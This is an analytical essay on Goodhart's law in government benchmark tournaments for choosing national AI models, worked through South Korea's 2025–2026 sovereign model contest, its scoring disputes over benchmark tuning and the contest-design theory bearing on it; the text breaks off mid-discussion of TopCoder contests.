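# Goodhart risks when governments pick national AI models through benchmark tournaments

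## What a national model tournament is and how a score can mislead

In a national model tournament, a government supports several domestic AI developers, scores their models, and drops the lowest-ranked teams round by round until one or two remain. The models are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text and then answer questions, write code or carry out tasks for a user. A national, or "sovereign", model is one that a country's own organisations can train, alter and run without depending on a foreign company.

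Governments usually want a national model because they depend on foreign ones. The most capable models come from a few American firms, and *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) points out that those firms and the US government decide who may use them. The US government temporarily banned one leading model, Anthropic's Fable 5. Free models that anyone can download only partly solve this problem, since their makers can tighten the licences or stop releasing new versions. A government that wants its own model has to find a developer able to build one, and at first it has little evidence beyond the developers' promises. A tournament lets it delay the choice until there are models to compare.

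The prizes are large for the firms involved. South Korea's tournament is the fullest example, and Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, expects it to name two finalists in February 2027. The Asia Business Daily's *Only the Top 2 Will Survive* lists the support offered in its first months: 31 billion won (about $22 million) to rent 1,000 graphics processing units, the chips used for training, for a single team; shared data worth 10 billion won; 2.8 billion won for each team to build its own datasets; and help with labour costs. The prizes also include the standing of a "national representative". When a team drops out, its resources go to the remaining teams, so keeping a place in the ranking can bring more material support as well as prestige.

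### Benchmarks and leaderboards

Much of the ranking depends on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

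A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace ranking by benchmark to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, had spent years funding grand promises about AI and needed a way to tell whether anyone was making progress. DARPA set concrete problems, published data for building programs to solve them, and scored the programs on other data their builders had not seen. A ministry that picks AI developers by benchmark is therefore using benchmarks for something close to their original purpose.

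A benchmark score supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a model's average score on a test is a fair estimate of how it would do on further questions of the same kind, provided that the test data played no part in building the model, the questions are independent draws from one pool, and there are enough of them. Even then, the estimate applies only to that pool of questions. Whether the score is also evidence of "reasoning", or of usefulness in a tax office, is a matter of construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the thing one cares about. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths paper for students without calculators. Examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's high marks are little evidence of how well it handles awkward numbers.

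### Goodhart's law

All of this holds for a score that nobody has a reason to inflate. A measure becomes less reliable once people gain by raising it, which is known as Goodhart's law.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had seen something similar himself. In 1970 he and his colleagues found that the amount of money in the British economy seemed to have a stable relation to incomes and interest rates. The finding was one of the Bank's arguments for lifting its direct limits on lending in 1971. Within a couple of years the relation had broken down, which Goodhart attributed largely to banks competing for deposits by offering much higher interest rates. In a paper for a July 1975 conference in Sydney, he wrote that a pattern observed in statistics is liable to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia credits that paper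 with the first reference to Goodhart's law.

Campbell (1979), in *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, argued that the more a society bases its decisions on a number, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the number, and the more the number distorts what it was supposed to track. For example, police departments under pressure to solve a larger share of crimes could leave complaints unrecorded. The wording most people now quote comes from Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, an anthropologist's essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was also thinking of exam results. The more everyone expects students to get a good class of degree, the less the degree class separates one student from another. This matters for a tournament because its whole purpose is to separate entrants.

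Goodhart's law groups together several failures that have different causes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant is the most ordinary. Picking the model with the highest score also selects for whatever else raised the score, including luck. If ten equally good models enter a contest, one of them will still come first. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting basketball players on height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest recruit is probably not the best player.

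In the extremal variant, someone pushes the score into a range where its old relation to quality no longer holds. Suppose that, among ordinary models, those that work longer on a problem score higher and are also more useful. A team could top the table by building a model that spends an hour on every question, which no public office would want. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the change in behaviour is abrupt.

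Causal failures begin with the organiser, who acts on something that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers run long, but selecting for length makes answers longer without improving them. If a ministry noticed this pattern and told its teams to write longer answers, length would stop being a sign of quality.

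The adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires a second party with its own aims. The ministry wants a good model, while the developer wants to stay in the contest. A developer who knows which benchmark will decide the result can train on imitations of its questions. This is known in the industry as benchmaxing, which means tuning a model to a particular test's format and task types so that its score rises more than its general ability. Manheim and Garrabrant also class Campbell's law as adversarial, along with the (possibly untrue) story of British officials in India who paid a bounty on dead cobras and so gave people a reason to breed them. The officials created that motive themselves, as a ministry does when it runs a tournament.

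### What a ten-point lead is worth

A contest with strict rules might keep benchmaxing down. It could not get rid of the regressional effect, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable for any inexact measure. To see how large the effect can be, split a model's score into three parts:

*score = true quality + test-specific tuning + noise*

True quality is what the government would pay for if it could see it, measured on the same scale as the score. It can include safety and reliability as well as skill. Test-specific tuning means the points a developer gains by preparing for this particular test and would lose on another test of the same ability. Noise is everything else that affects the score, including which questions came up, variation in the model's answers between runs, and a chance fit between the model's strengths and the test's topics.

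Now set tuning at zero, so that nobody games anything, and suppose that true quality accounts for 60% of the variation in scores between models and noise for the other 40%. (The 60% is an illustration, not a measurement.) If noise is unrelated to quality and both follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, then the best estimate of a model's quality lies 60% of the way from the average to its score:

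*expected quality = average + 0.6 × (score − average)*

The 0.6 is the variance of quality divided by the variance of scores. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that two of the Korean entrants, Motif Technologies and Upstage, scored 47 and 37 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (AAII), a private firm's composite of several benchmarks. If comparable models average 37, the best estimate of quality is 37 for Upstage's model and 37 + 0.6 × 10 = 43 for Motif's. The ten-point lead in score therefore predicts only a six-point lead in quality, even without misconduct. The six-point gap doesn't depend on the assumed average, which cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other.

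The lead shrinks but the order stays the same. A government with no other information should still back the higher scorer, and the formula also gives a rough estimate of how often that choice would be wrong. If scores across the wider field have a standard deviation of ten points, a model with a ten-point lead is actually better about 80% of the time. For a two-point lead, which is what Upstage had over SK Telecom's model at 35, the figure is about 57%. Gaps of that size may well decide who goes out in a tournament that eliminates one team at each stage. Published results rarely help readers judge these gaps. In Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks, only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

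If every team tunes equally, all the scores rise by the same amount and the ranking stays the same, so inflated scores alone don't prove that the choice was bad. Unequal tuning makes the scores a less reliable guide to quality. Suppose tuning varies between teams as much as noise does and is unrelated to quality. Quality's share of the variation in scores then drops from 60 parts in 100 to 60 in 140, and the ten-point lead now predicts a quality lead of only about 4.3 points.

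*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a sum of the same form, a goal plus a discrepancy, and finds only a weak Goodhart effect when the discrepancy is normally distributed. But if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that it is occasionally enormous, higher scores go with lower quality among the top scorers. A contest in which most teams tune lightly and one tunes relentlessly might resemble this case, though with only four or five entrants it would be hard to tell from the scores alone.

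### Copying, practising and improving

The formula treats tuning and quality as separate, and sometimes they are. Campbell describes a programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors turned out to be teaching the answers to specific items on the final test. The AI equivalent is contamination, where a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them. The model can then recite answers, and any points it gains that way count as tuning rather than quality.

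Training on similar tasks is harder to judge. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) contrasts a model that has seen three school maths problems of a certain style with one that has seen 10,000. The first model may actually need to reason to solve the next such problem, whereas the second can rely on something like "muscle memory". The schools Campbell described had the same difficulty. Everyone agreed that teaching the answers was scandalous, but people were still arguing about whether a tutor could use similar items from other tests.

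A team can use test results honestly to improve its model. For example, if the model fails questions about long contracts, the team might find that it loses track of the early clauses and train it to handle long documents of every sort. The score would then rise because the model had improved.

In practice, improving a model and drilling it for a test start the same way, even though they differ in principle. The developer finds the questions the model gets wrong and trains it on more material like them. Whether the gain counts as quality depends on how far it carries over to tasks outside the test, which the developer may not know at that stage, and on what the government wants. Ten thousand school maths problems are good training for a school maths tutor, but they help much less if a ministry wants a model that can reason about unfamiliar problems, even though the score rises by the same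 amount.

The history of benchmarks makes scores even harder to interpret, because builders were originally meant to practise for the task being tested. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a recipe that splits the data into a training set, which builders may use as they like, and a test set, which is used to rank the results. A program that had practised on thousands of handwritten digits and could then read new ones had done its job, because reading digits was all anyone wanted from it. A general-purpose model has no such single job, and its developer chooses the training data, usually in private.

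Inspecting the training data would only partly settle whether a model's score reflects general skill. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on whether language models have minds, observes that clear proof of copying is rare because developers treat their training data as proprietary. Someone also has to decide how different a question must be from the training examples to count as new, and there is no obvious threshold. Developers who do check tend to look for copies. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, searching for exact matches, near-duplicates and similarity of meaning. Such a search can catch a paraphrased question, but it cannot show whether the tasks that pass have taught a model a general skill or only the kind of task used in benchmarks.

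A government choosing between developers can leave some of this unsettled, because it only needs to choose the right model. Heavy tuning of scores does no harm to that choice if the best model still wins, and the wrong model can come first even when the scores are honest. A tournament should therefore be judged by whether it selects the model the government would have chosen if it knew every entrant's true quality, including safety and reliability. No government has that knowledge, but people can look for evidence by checking whether the winner keeps its lead on questions no team has seen and whether any eliminated model later serves its users better.

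## South Korea's tournament, 2025 to 2026

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched its tournament in 2025, hoping for home-grown models that could rival the leading American and Chinese ones. Koreans call it Dokpamo, short for the independent AI foundation model project. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that others can adapt to their own uses. The ministry started with five teams, each a consortium built around one developer (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*). The developers were LG AI Research and the mobile operator SK Telecom, which belong to two of the country's largest conglomerates; Naver Cloud, part of the company that runs Korea's main search engine; NC AI, which comes out of a games company; and Upstage, a start-up.

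The project showed its models publicly in Seoul on 30 December 2025 and made its first cut in January, eliminating Naver Cloud and NC AI. LG AI Research had the best benchmark result, 33.6 points out of 40. The government then changed its original rules and opened a separate selection for one extra team. Lee reports that this drew criticism. Motif Technologies, a start-up with a small research staff, won the place and entered the second round without competing in the first.

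### The rules of the second round

By August 2026 the four teams had new models ready. Han and Kim (2026), in *[Exclusive] Second Round of Dokpamo*, report that LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion, Motif 3 has 314 billion and Upstage's model has 250 billion.

The ministry awarded up to 100 points. The breakdown below comes from 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*.

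| Part | Points | Who or what set the score |
|---|---|---|
| AAII | 25 | Nine tests run by Artificial Analysis |
| NIA benchmark | 15 | Tests in seven fields, run by the National Information Society Agency |
| Expert review | 35 | Ten outside experts |
| Specialist users | 15 | 49 heads of AI start-ups |
| Ordinary users | 10 | 185 citizens |

Artificial Analysis, based in San Francisco, runs all the AAII tests itself rather than relying on developers' figures. The version in force that August gave 34% of its weight to agent tasks, in which a model carries out a job in several steps using tools. Coding and scientific reasoning each had 24%, and general abilities had 18%. These weights come from 이 (2026), in *[시론] 모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가*, a newspaper column that also points out that the AAII tests models only in English. The AAII made up a quarter of the marks in the contest for Korea's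 national model, so that quarter did not measure ability in Korean.

The NIA benchmark partly made up for this. Its seven fields were mathematics, knowledge, understanding of long texts, safety, reliability, Korean, and following instructions.

Three of the ten experts came from industry, five from universities and two from research institutes. They could give 10 points for a team's strategy and technology, 10 for its results and plans, and 15 for its likely wider impact and contribution. The ministry had raised the last category from 10 points in the first round after people called for more attention to independence and practical use. The experts also checked that each model met a minimum standard of independence. Some of their points were therefore for a team's plans, which no test of the finished model could have measured.

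The citizens' panel was new. About 1,400 people applied, and the ministry drew 200 of them at random, with quotas for sex and age. Some dropped out over conflicts of interest or never sent in their answers, which left 185. The ministry filtered out block voting, where someone gives one company full marks or the lowest possible mark. It did not hide the developers' names from either user panel, which later became one of the main complaints about the round.

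### The benchmaxing dispute

Artificial Analysis published its results on 13 August, five days before the ministry's decision. The two start-ups, Motif (47) and Upstage (37), scored higher than SK Telecom (35) and LG (31). LG had ranked first on the January benchmarks and now ranked last. 서 (2026) calls the result an upset in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*.

LG's fall can be explained without assuming wrongdoing. All the teams had new models, and the tests had evidently changed too, since LG's 33.6 points in January were 84% of the benchmark marks available, while the best team in August earned about 62%. But among the three developers that took part in both rounds (LG, SK Telecom and Upstage), LG ranked first on the benchmarks in January and last in August. A ministry that relied on benchmarks alone would have reached opposite conclusions about LG within eight months.

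Suspicion about the scores had begun before they came out. AfterQuery, an American data company, finds where a model does badly on benchmarks and sells data and training methods to improve those areas. It reportedly approached teams in the tournament around the time of ICML, a large machine-learning conference held in Korea in July. According to 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*, it told teams that its data and methods could raise their scores on particular benchmarks. By mid-August people in the industry were alleging that some teams had analysed the kinds of question their models got wrong, then bought or built similar material to train on. Nobody accused them of training on the actual questions and answers.

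Artificial Analysis gave its own view in an email to 김 (2026), in *독파모 ‘벤치맥싱’ 논란에 AAII 입장…"평가 방법론 지속 업데이트"*. The firm called it normal to use benchmarks to find and fix a model's weaknesses, but warned against tuning that lifts only the score. To catch this, it examines models' answers, their written reasoning, the logs of their runs and the distribution of scores. It also argued that the index is hard to game because it has nine parts, so that a gain in one area which doesn't carry over to other tasks has only a limited effect on the total. It would not tell the reporter whether it had ever found signs of overfitting, or what it would do with a model's score if it did. (A model is overfitted when it has learned its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones.)

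The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to look into the Korean models. At the briefing on 18 August, officials reported that the firm had found no proof of systematic memorisation or overfitting. Second Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said the ministry had also checked through the expert review and concluded that the competition was fair. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, reports that benchmaxing played no part in the marks.

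People in the industry were not satisfied, because Artificial Analysis sees only a model's outputs, including its logs and written reasoning. An examiner can't tell from these what was in the training data. Such a check may catch recitation, but a model that had practised on thousands of imitation banking tasks would leave nothing odd in the logs.

The dispute came to focus on Motif after AfterQuery announced on LinkedIn that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif 3. AfterQuery highlighted the model's results on four benchmarks. 서 (2026), in *[단독] '독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업"* compares these benchmarks with the contents of the AAII. Two of them, which test tool use in banking and work at a computer's command line, were part of the index at the time, and a third had been part of an earlier version.

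Motif's chief executive denied that the company had bought the data to raise its score. He said that AfterQuery sells data for many kinds of agent task, and that a model has to handle many kinds of task to be generally useful. If the score rose by a point or two, he said, it was because the model had become a better agent. Rivals replied that Motif should publish its scores from before and after the collaboration. One industry source pointed out that SK Telecom had openly brought its own data supplier, Selectstar, into its consortium.

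Before-and-after scores on the AAII wouldn't settle much, since we would expect a rise under both accounts. A comparison on agent tasks unlike those in AfterQuery's data would be more useful, but nobody has published one. Motif bought training data of a kind that helps on two of the nine tests, but no one has shown that it broke any rules, and the size of any artificial gain is unknown.

### Motif's elimination and its objection

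On 18 August the ministry eliminated Motif. The company said its Motif 3 model ranked tenth in the world on the AAII and was the best from outside the United States and China. Ryu praised Motif's technology but said its model had done somewhat worse than the others on usability and practical application.

The ministry at first published only averages and the gaps between the best and worst teams. Two days later it added the top score in each part. *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은* (유, 2026) reports that Motif initially accepted the decision, then changed its mind after nine days and filed an objection. Motif wanted the detailed scores and the experts' criteria, asked whether the user tests had been blind, and complained about how the ministry had converted AAII scores into points. It did not ask for its place back, and it had already ruled out taking part in the third round.

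The ministry released the full scores on the evening of 27 August, the day Motif announced its objection. *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"* (장, 김 and 이, 2026) gives the four totals and Motif's marks, and *[단독] 독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토* (김, 2026) gives every team's user score. The figures marked ≈ are calculated from those totals, the top scores and the averages, and could be off by about 0.2.

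| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | ≈22.2 | ≈29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | ≈22.7 | ≈29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | ≈20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG, the last team to survive. It scored 4.0 points more than LG on the benchmarks, but 2.4 fewer with the experts and 4.8 fewer with the users. Its benchmark lead came entirely from the AAII, where it earned 11.9 points. It came last on the NIA benchmark with 12.7, but the best of the four teams had only 13.4, so the NIA results are weak evidence for or against Motif's lead on the AAII.

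#### The conversion

The AAII runs from 0 to 100 and was worth 25 points, so the ministry divided each score by four. Scores of 47, 37, 35 and 31 became about 11.8, 9.3, 8.8 and 7.8. (Motif's official figure is 11.9 because its score before rounding was 47.4.) Motif objected that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about four.

Suppose the ministry had instead given the top score all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion. Each team would then earn its AAII score × 25/47. Taking away the points each team actually received for the AAII and adding the new ones gives these totals:

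| Team | AAII points received | AAII points if the top score earns 25 | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 8.8 | 18.6 | 70.6 − 8.8 + 18.6 = 80.4 |
| Upstage | 9.3 | 19.7 | 69.9 − 9.3 + 19.7 = 80.3 |
| Motif | 11.9 | 25.0 | 65.8 − 11.9 + 25.0 = 78.9 |
| LG AI Research | 7.8 | 16.5 | 69.0 − 7.8 + 16.5 = 77.7 |

LG would have come last and Motif would have gone through. Nothing about the models has changed, only the arithmetic.

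This calculation favours Motif because it rescales only the AAII. If all five parts had been rescaled so that the best team in each earned full marks, Motif would again have come last, with roughly 89.7 points to LG's 90.4. Rescaling helps Motif on the AAII but also widens its deficits in the expert and user scores.

The AAII separated the teams more than two of the other three assessments did. The gap between first and last was about 16% of the marks available on the AAII, compared with 5% on the NIA benchmark, 7% in the expert review and 20% in the user tests. Motif's complaint therefore holds only if a gap on the AAII means more than a gap of the same relative size elsewhere. That may be true, but it depends on which evidence to trust, which can't be settled by dividing by four or any other number.

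The ministry said in its defence that it had agreed the criteria with the teams and announced them publicly. A rival company likewise said that all four teams had worked out the criteria together over several meetings. If so, Motif had a chance to object to the formula at the right time, before it knew the results. Han and Kim, though, thought it worth examining whether the ministry had explained the calculation well enough to the companies.

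#### The user panels

The 25 points from users decided whether Motif or LG was eliminated, which is awkward for the ministry. Ryu told reporters that no single part of the evaluation had been decisive and that the citizens' vote had not changed the outcome. He was right about the citizens' vote, because Motif would still have come last without it, with 60.1 points to LG's 61.4. But if the scores from both user panels are excluded, LG comes last with 50.1 points, behind Upstage with 51.8, Motif with 51.7 and SK Telecom with 51.5.

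Those users knew whose model they were marking. Some of the teams argued that a familiar name could earn a company points its answers did not deserve. The names would have to account for 3.2 of the 4.8 points between Motif and LG, about two thirds of the gap, to be the reason Motif lost its place. Upstage is also a start-up, and its 18.1 was close to the marks of the two conglomerates, so not every small company suffered. But Upstage may be better known than Motif, and as 김 notes, nobody has established how much the names affected the scores.

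Users may also have been judging more than the model. One software executive, quoted by 서 (2026) in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, observed that ease of use also depends on the interface and the tools around a model. A low mark might reflect a clumsy website. Penalizing that could be fair if the ministry wants a product people will use next year. The interface matters less if the ministry is choosing a developer to fund for the long term, since an interface is much easier to fix than a model.

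#### The outcome

Motif's rivals accused it of shifting its complaint, first demanding the scores and, once it had them, attacking the expert review and the choice of judges. One rival did agree that the expert review was opaque. The ministry had published a single mark out of 35 for each team, without explaining how it had picked the judges or how they had arrived at their marks.

The ministry had said that its review would focus on unfairness in procedure or form, which left little room to argue about whether the criteria picked the best model. On 10 September the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), the public body handling Motif's objection, told the company that it had dismissed the objection. The document gave no reasons and did not address Motif's points, according to 김 (2026), in *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*. The ministry promised to explain the grounds to the company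 separately.

### The judges who served more than once

The choice of judges came up again on 15 October, when a National Assembly committee questioned NIPA in its annual audit. Records submitted to the Assembly showed that five of the eight judges in the extra selection that admitted Motif had already judged at an earlier stage of the programme. Three of the five had sat on the panel for the first round, when Naver Cloud and NC AI were eliminated.

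최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*, also reports that across all of NIPA's evaluations over five years, 4,326 of the agency's 7,521 registered judges never judged anything. Among the 3,195 who did, the busiest tenth handled 38% of the work, and one person served 38 times. NIPA's president said the agency had been widening its pool of judges and would review repeat service.

None of this shows that a judge was biased, and the finding concerns the panel that admitted Motif, not the one that eliminated it. Experienced judges may be more consistent, but if the same few people judge at several stages, they can carry a mistaken belief about what makes a good developer from one stage to the next. A new panel would have some chance of correcting it, though Korea may not have enough experts to form many new panels. One of Motif's rivals opposed naming the judges because anyone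 named could not serve again, and said that the pool of domestic experts was so small that people had discussed bringing in professors from abroad.

### The third round

LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage have until the end of January 2027 to improve their models. The ministry plans to finish the evaluation in mid-February and keep two of the three. In the meantime, each team can use about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips, up from about 768 in the first half of 2026. Renting the chips for six months costs around 40 billion won per team.

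The rules for this round are changing as the teams work. On 27 August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, questioned whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI was changing every three to six months. 서 (2026) reports in *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용* that ministry officials proposed a "moving target" for the third round because they had seen the field turn towards agents, difficult reasoning and coding during the second. They would discuss the direction of development and the method of evaluation with the teams, and adjust the criteria to fit.

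Changing the evaluation criteria during the tournament has an obvious appeal after the AfterQuery affair, because teams can't spend six months preparing for a test that the ministry has not yet chosen. It also stops the ministry from picking a winner by last year's standards. But the teams will help decide what changes, and each has an interest in favouring its own strengths. In August, two of the surviving companies were already talking about changing how the scores were weighted, and one wanted benchmarks to count for less. All three survivors had scored lower than Motif on the AAII. A late change also makes it harder for a losing team to tell a sensible update from a rule that favoured a competitor.

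Cutting the weight of benchmarks would still require trusting someone's judgement. A person at one of the companies warned that the experts' and users' scores would then count for more, and that giving more weight to an expert review nobody could inspect might make matters worse.

The ministry and the teams have also discussed hiding company and model names from the user panels. In early November 김 found that this was still undecided, although one industry source said the talks were moving toward hiding them. The government worried that users could identify a model by asking it questions. Some teams replied that a few correct guesses would still be better than telling every user the names at the start.

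When the ministry announced the August result, it had not decided whether to hold a fourth round for the two finalists. It was also considering a separate effort to build a model at the level of the world's best, possibly through a company owned jointly by several developers.

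## The case for a contest on a published score

There is a serious case for having a ministry announce a test, let any developer enter, publish every score and fund whoever does best. At least one company still in South Korea's tournament instead wants benchmarks to count for less in the next round.

Such a contest should cost the ministry little. Artificial Analysis already tests models from all over the world, and adding four Korean ones is presumably less work than recruiting expert judges and two panels of users.

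Officials would also find it hard to manipulate a published score. Anyone could read the AAII results five days before the ministry's decision, so when the ministry eliminated the top scorer, people knew to ask why. The other marks were much harder to check. Park (2026), in *Three-Way Race for the Top Spot*, reports a request for nine disclosures, including how the ministry chose its experts and excluded conflicts of interest, the order in which users saw the models, and what stopped anyone from taking part twice. Officials still choose the test and decide how many points it is worth, but they can do both before they know the results, whereas a judge sees the entrant before giving a mark.

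Newcomers may gain the most. Motif was a year and a half old and had about 30 developers when it announced that an early version of its model had scored 44 on the AAII. 서 (2026), in *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입*, reports the company's claim that it got there in about five months, using some 700 chips supplied by the government. Few panels would have predicted this from the firm's record. (Motif did need a panel to let it into the tournament, which an open contest would not have required.)

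Finally, a contest can pay for work that a ministry could not describe in a contract. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, explains that research contracts often fail because the sponsor can't observe the work and a court can't verify the outcome. A ministry can hardly order a training method that nobody has invented yet, but to award a prize it only has to compare the results.

### Motif's argument for full weight

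Motif objected on much the same grounds. The company told Lee that a 16-point gap on the AAII was so large that the ministry should explain to the industry why the experts had disagreed with it. Kim (2026), in *National AI Team Fails at 'Point Allocation Design'*, went further and blamed the scoring system for eliminating the Korean model with the highest world ranking. Park noticed that most of the experts' published comments were about business plans. The experts praised Upstage, for example, for linking its work to the web portal Daum, and LG for its strategy of working with international organisations.

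If the ministry had counted each AAII point as one point in the total instead of a quarter of a point, Motif would have come first with about 101 points, ahead of Upstage with 98, SK Telecom with 97 and LG with 92. The AAII would then have supplied 100 of the 175 points available, or 57%. Motif could have survived with a much smaller increase, since raising the AAII's maximum from 25 points to about 45, with everything else unchanged, would have brought it level with LG.

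Whether the AAII deserved that much weight depends on how reliable it is compared with the other parts. If luck affects the AAII less than the panels, there is a good argument for giving it more than a quarter of the points. The ministry could have estimated this by having a second panel mark the same models, or by repeating the tests with different questions, but it has published no such comparison.

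### Why a prize for rank draws out effort

In the standard theory of contests, a large lead earns no extra reward. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, studied contests in which prizes depend only on rank, so winning by one point pays as much as winning by sixteen. They wanted to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skill does not. They argued that the president's salary is a prize that makes vice-presidents work harder.

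Their model has two equally able contestants. Each one's result is the level it has worked to reach, μ, plus luck. The winner receives W₁ and the loser W₂. Working harder raises the chance of winning, but each further point of μ costs more than the one before. A contestant therefore keeps working until another point costs as much as it is worth:

*C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)*

C′(μ) is the cost of one more point, and g(0) is how much that point adds to the chance of winning when the two contestants are level. If luck follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, g(0) is 1/(2σ√π), or about 0.28/σ. So contestants work harder when the gap between the prizes is larger or luck plays a smaller part.

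Suppose two AI developers compete for support worth 40 billion won, the loser gets nothing, and luck moves each team's test score with a standard deviation of five points. When the teams are level, one more point raises a team's chance of winning by about 5.6 percentage points, which is worth about 2.26 billion won. If another point costs 0.2 billion won times the number of points the team has already gained, each team will stop at about 11.3 points, because beyond that another point would cost more than it is worth.

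| Gap between prizes (billion won) | Standard deviation of luck (points) | Value of one more point (billion won) | Points each team gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 2.26 | 11.3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.13 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.13 | 5.6 |

Doubling the amount of luck in a contest weakens a developer's incentive to invest by as much as halving the prize would. This favours a published score, provided that a long test involves less luck than the opinions of ten judges. A developer that can't tell what the judges want has less reason to spend money on pleasing them.

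Lazear and Rosen found, however, that their equilibrium can break down if luck plays too small a part, since a contestant who expects to lose may as well not try. Because their two contestants are equally able and work equally hard, luck alone decides who wins. The sponsor gets two better models but can't learn from the result which developer to keep. This part of the theory therefore supports using contests to motivate developers, but not to choose between them.

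Lazear and Rosen also showed that, for contestants who don't mind risk, paying for each unit of output or paying everyone who reaches a fixed standard can produce the same effort as a contest. Ranking has the advantage when it is easier to tell who did better than to measure how well each one did. This slightly weakens the case for a contest on a published score, because the score already measures how well each model did. A ministry that trusted the score could pay by the point instead. It might still prefer to rank the teams, because it doesn't know what score will be within reach in six months and has enough chips for only a few developers.

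### How many developers to admit

Openness to newcomers conflicts with another result of the theory, that large contests can discourage effort. In the example above, suppose several equally able teams compete in a single round and only the last-placed team loses its 40 billion won. With two or three teams, each gains 11.3 points. The gain falls to 10.3 with four teams, 9.3 with five and 6.2 with ten, because one more point is less likely to decide whether a team stays in.

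Taylor similarly concludes that a sponsor should limit entry, using a model of research as a search. In each period, a firm can pay for one attempt at an innovation of unpredictable value, and at the end it submits its best result. Its optimal strategy is to stop once it has something good enough. The more rivals a firm has, the smaller its chance of recovering the cost of another attempt.

Fullerton, Linster and colleagues (1999), in *Acquisition Reform*, tested Taylor's model on 103 people in a laboratory. The players paid for random numbers between 0 and 999, and the player with the highest number in each group won a prize. Most players did seem to stop once they had a good enough number, and the winning numbers were close to Taylor's predictions. But groups with many players and many periods tended to overspend. Fullerton and colleagues warned that long, crowded contests might push real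 firms towards bankruptcy, leaving the sponsor with fewer firms to choose from next time.

Firms also differ in ability, so a sponsor that limits entry has to admit the right ones. Fullerton and McAfee (1999) proposed auctioning the places in a way designed to attract the best-qualified firms. Their paper and Che and Gale's *Optimal Design of Research Contests* (2003) both identify conditions under which the best number of contestants is two. In Che and Gale's design, each of the two firms develops its innovation and then bids the prize it wants for it.

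Che and Gale add that the sponsor should handicap the more efficient of two firms. A clear favourite can win without trying very hard, and its rival may give up, so a closer race draws more effort from both. This conflicts with Motif's demand, since a sponsor interested only in effort might want to shrink the leader's advantage. The ministry had no such plan, and a sponsor trying to find the best developer would have good reason to avoid handicaps.

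Evidence from real contests is more favourable to open entry. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, analysed 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a website where programmers race to solve problems in 75 minutes. The site divided entrants into virtual rooms, usually of 15 to 20 people. Some people signed up but didn't appear, so rooms given the same problem varied in size, and Boudreau and colleagues could compare them while adjusting for skill.

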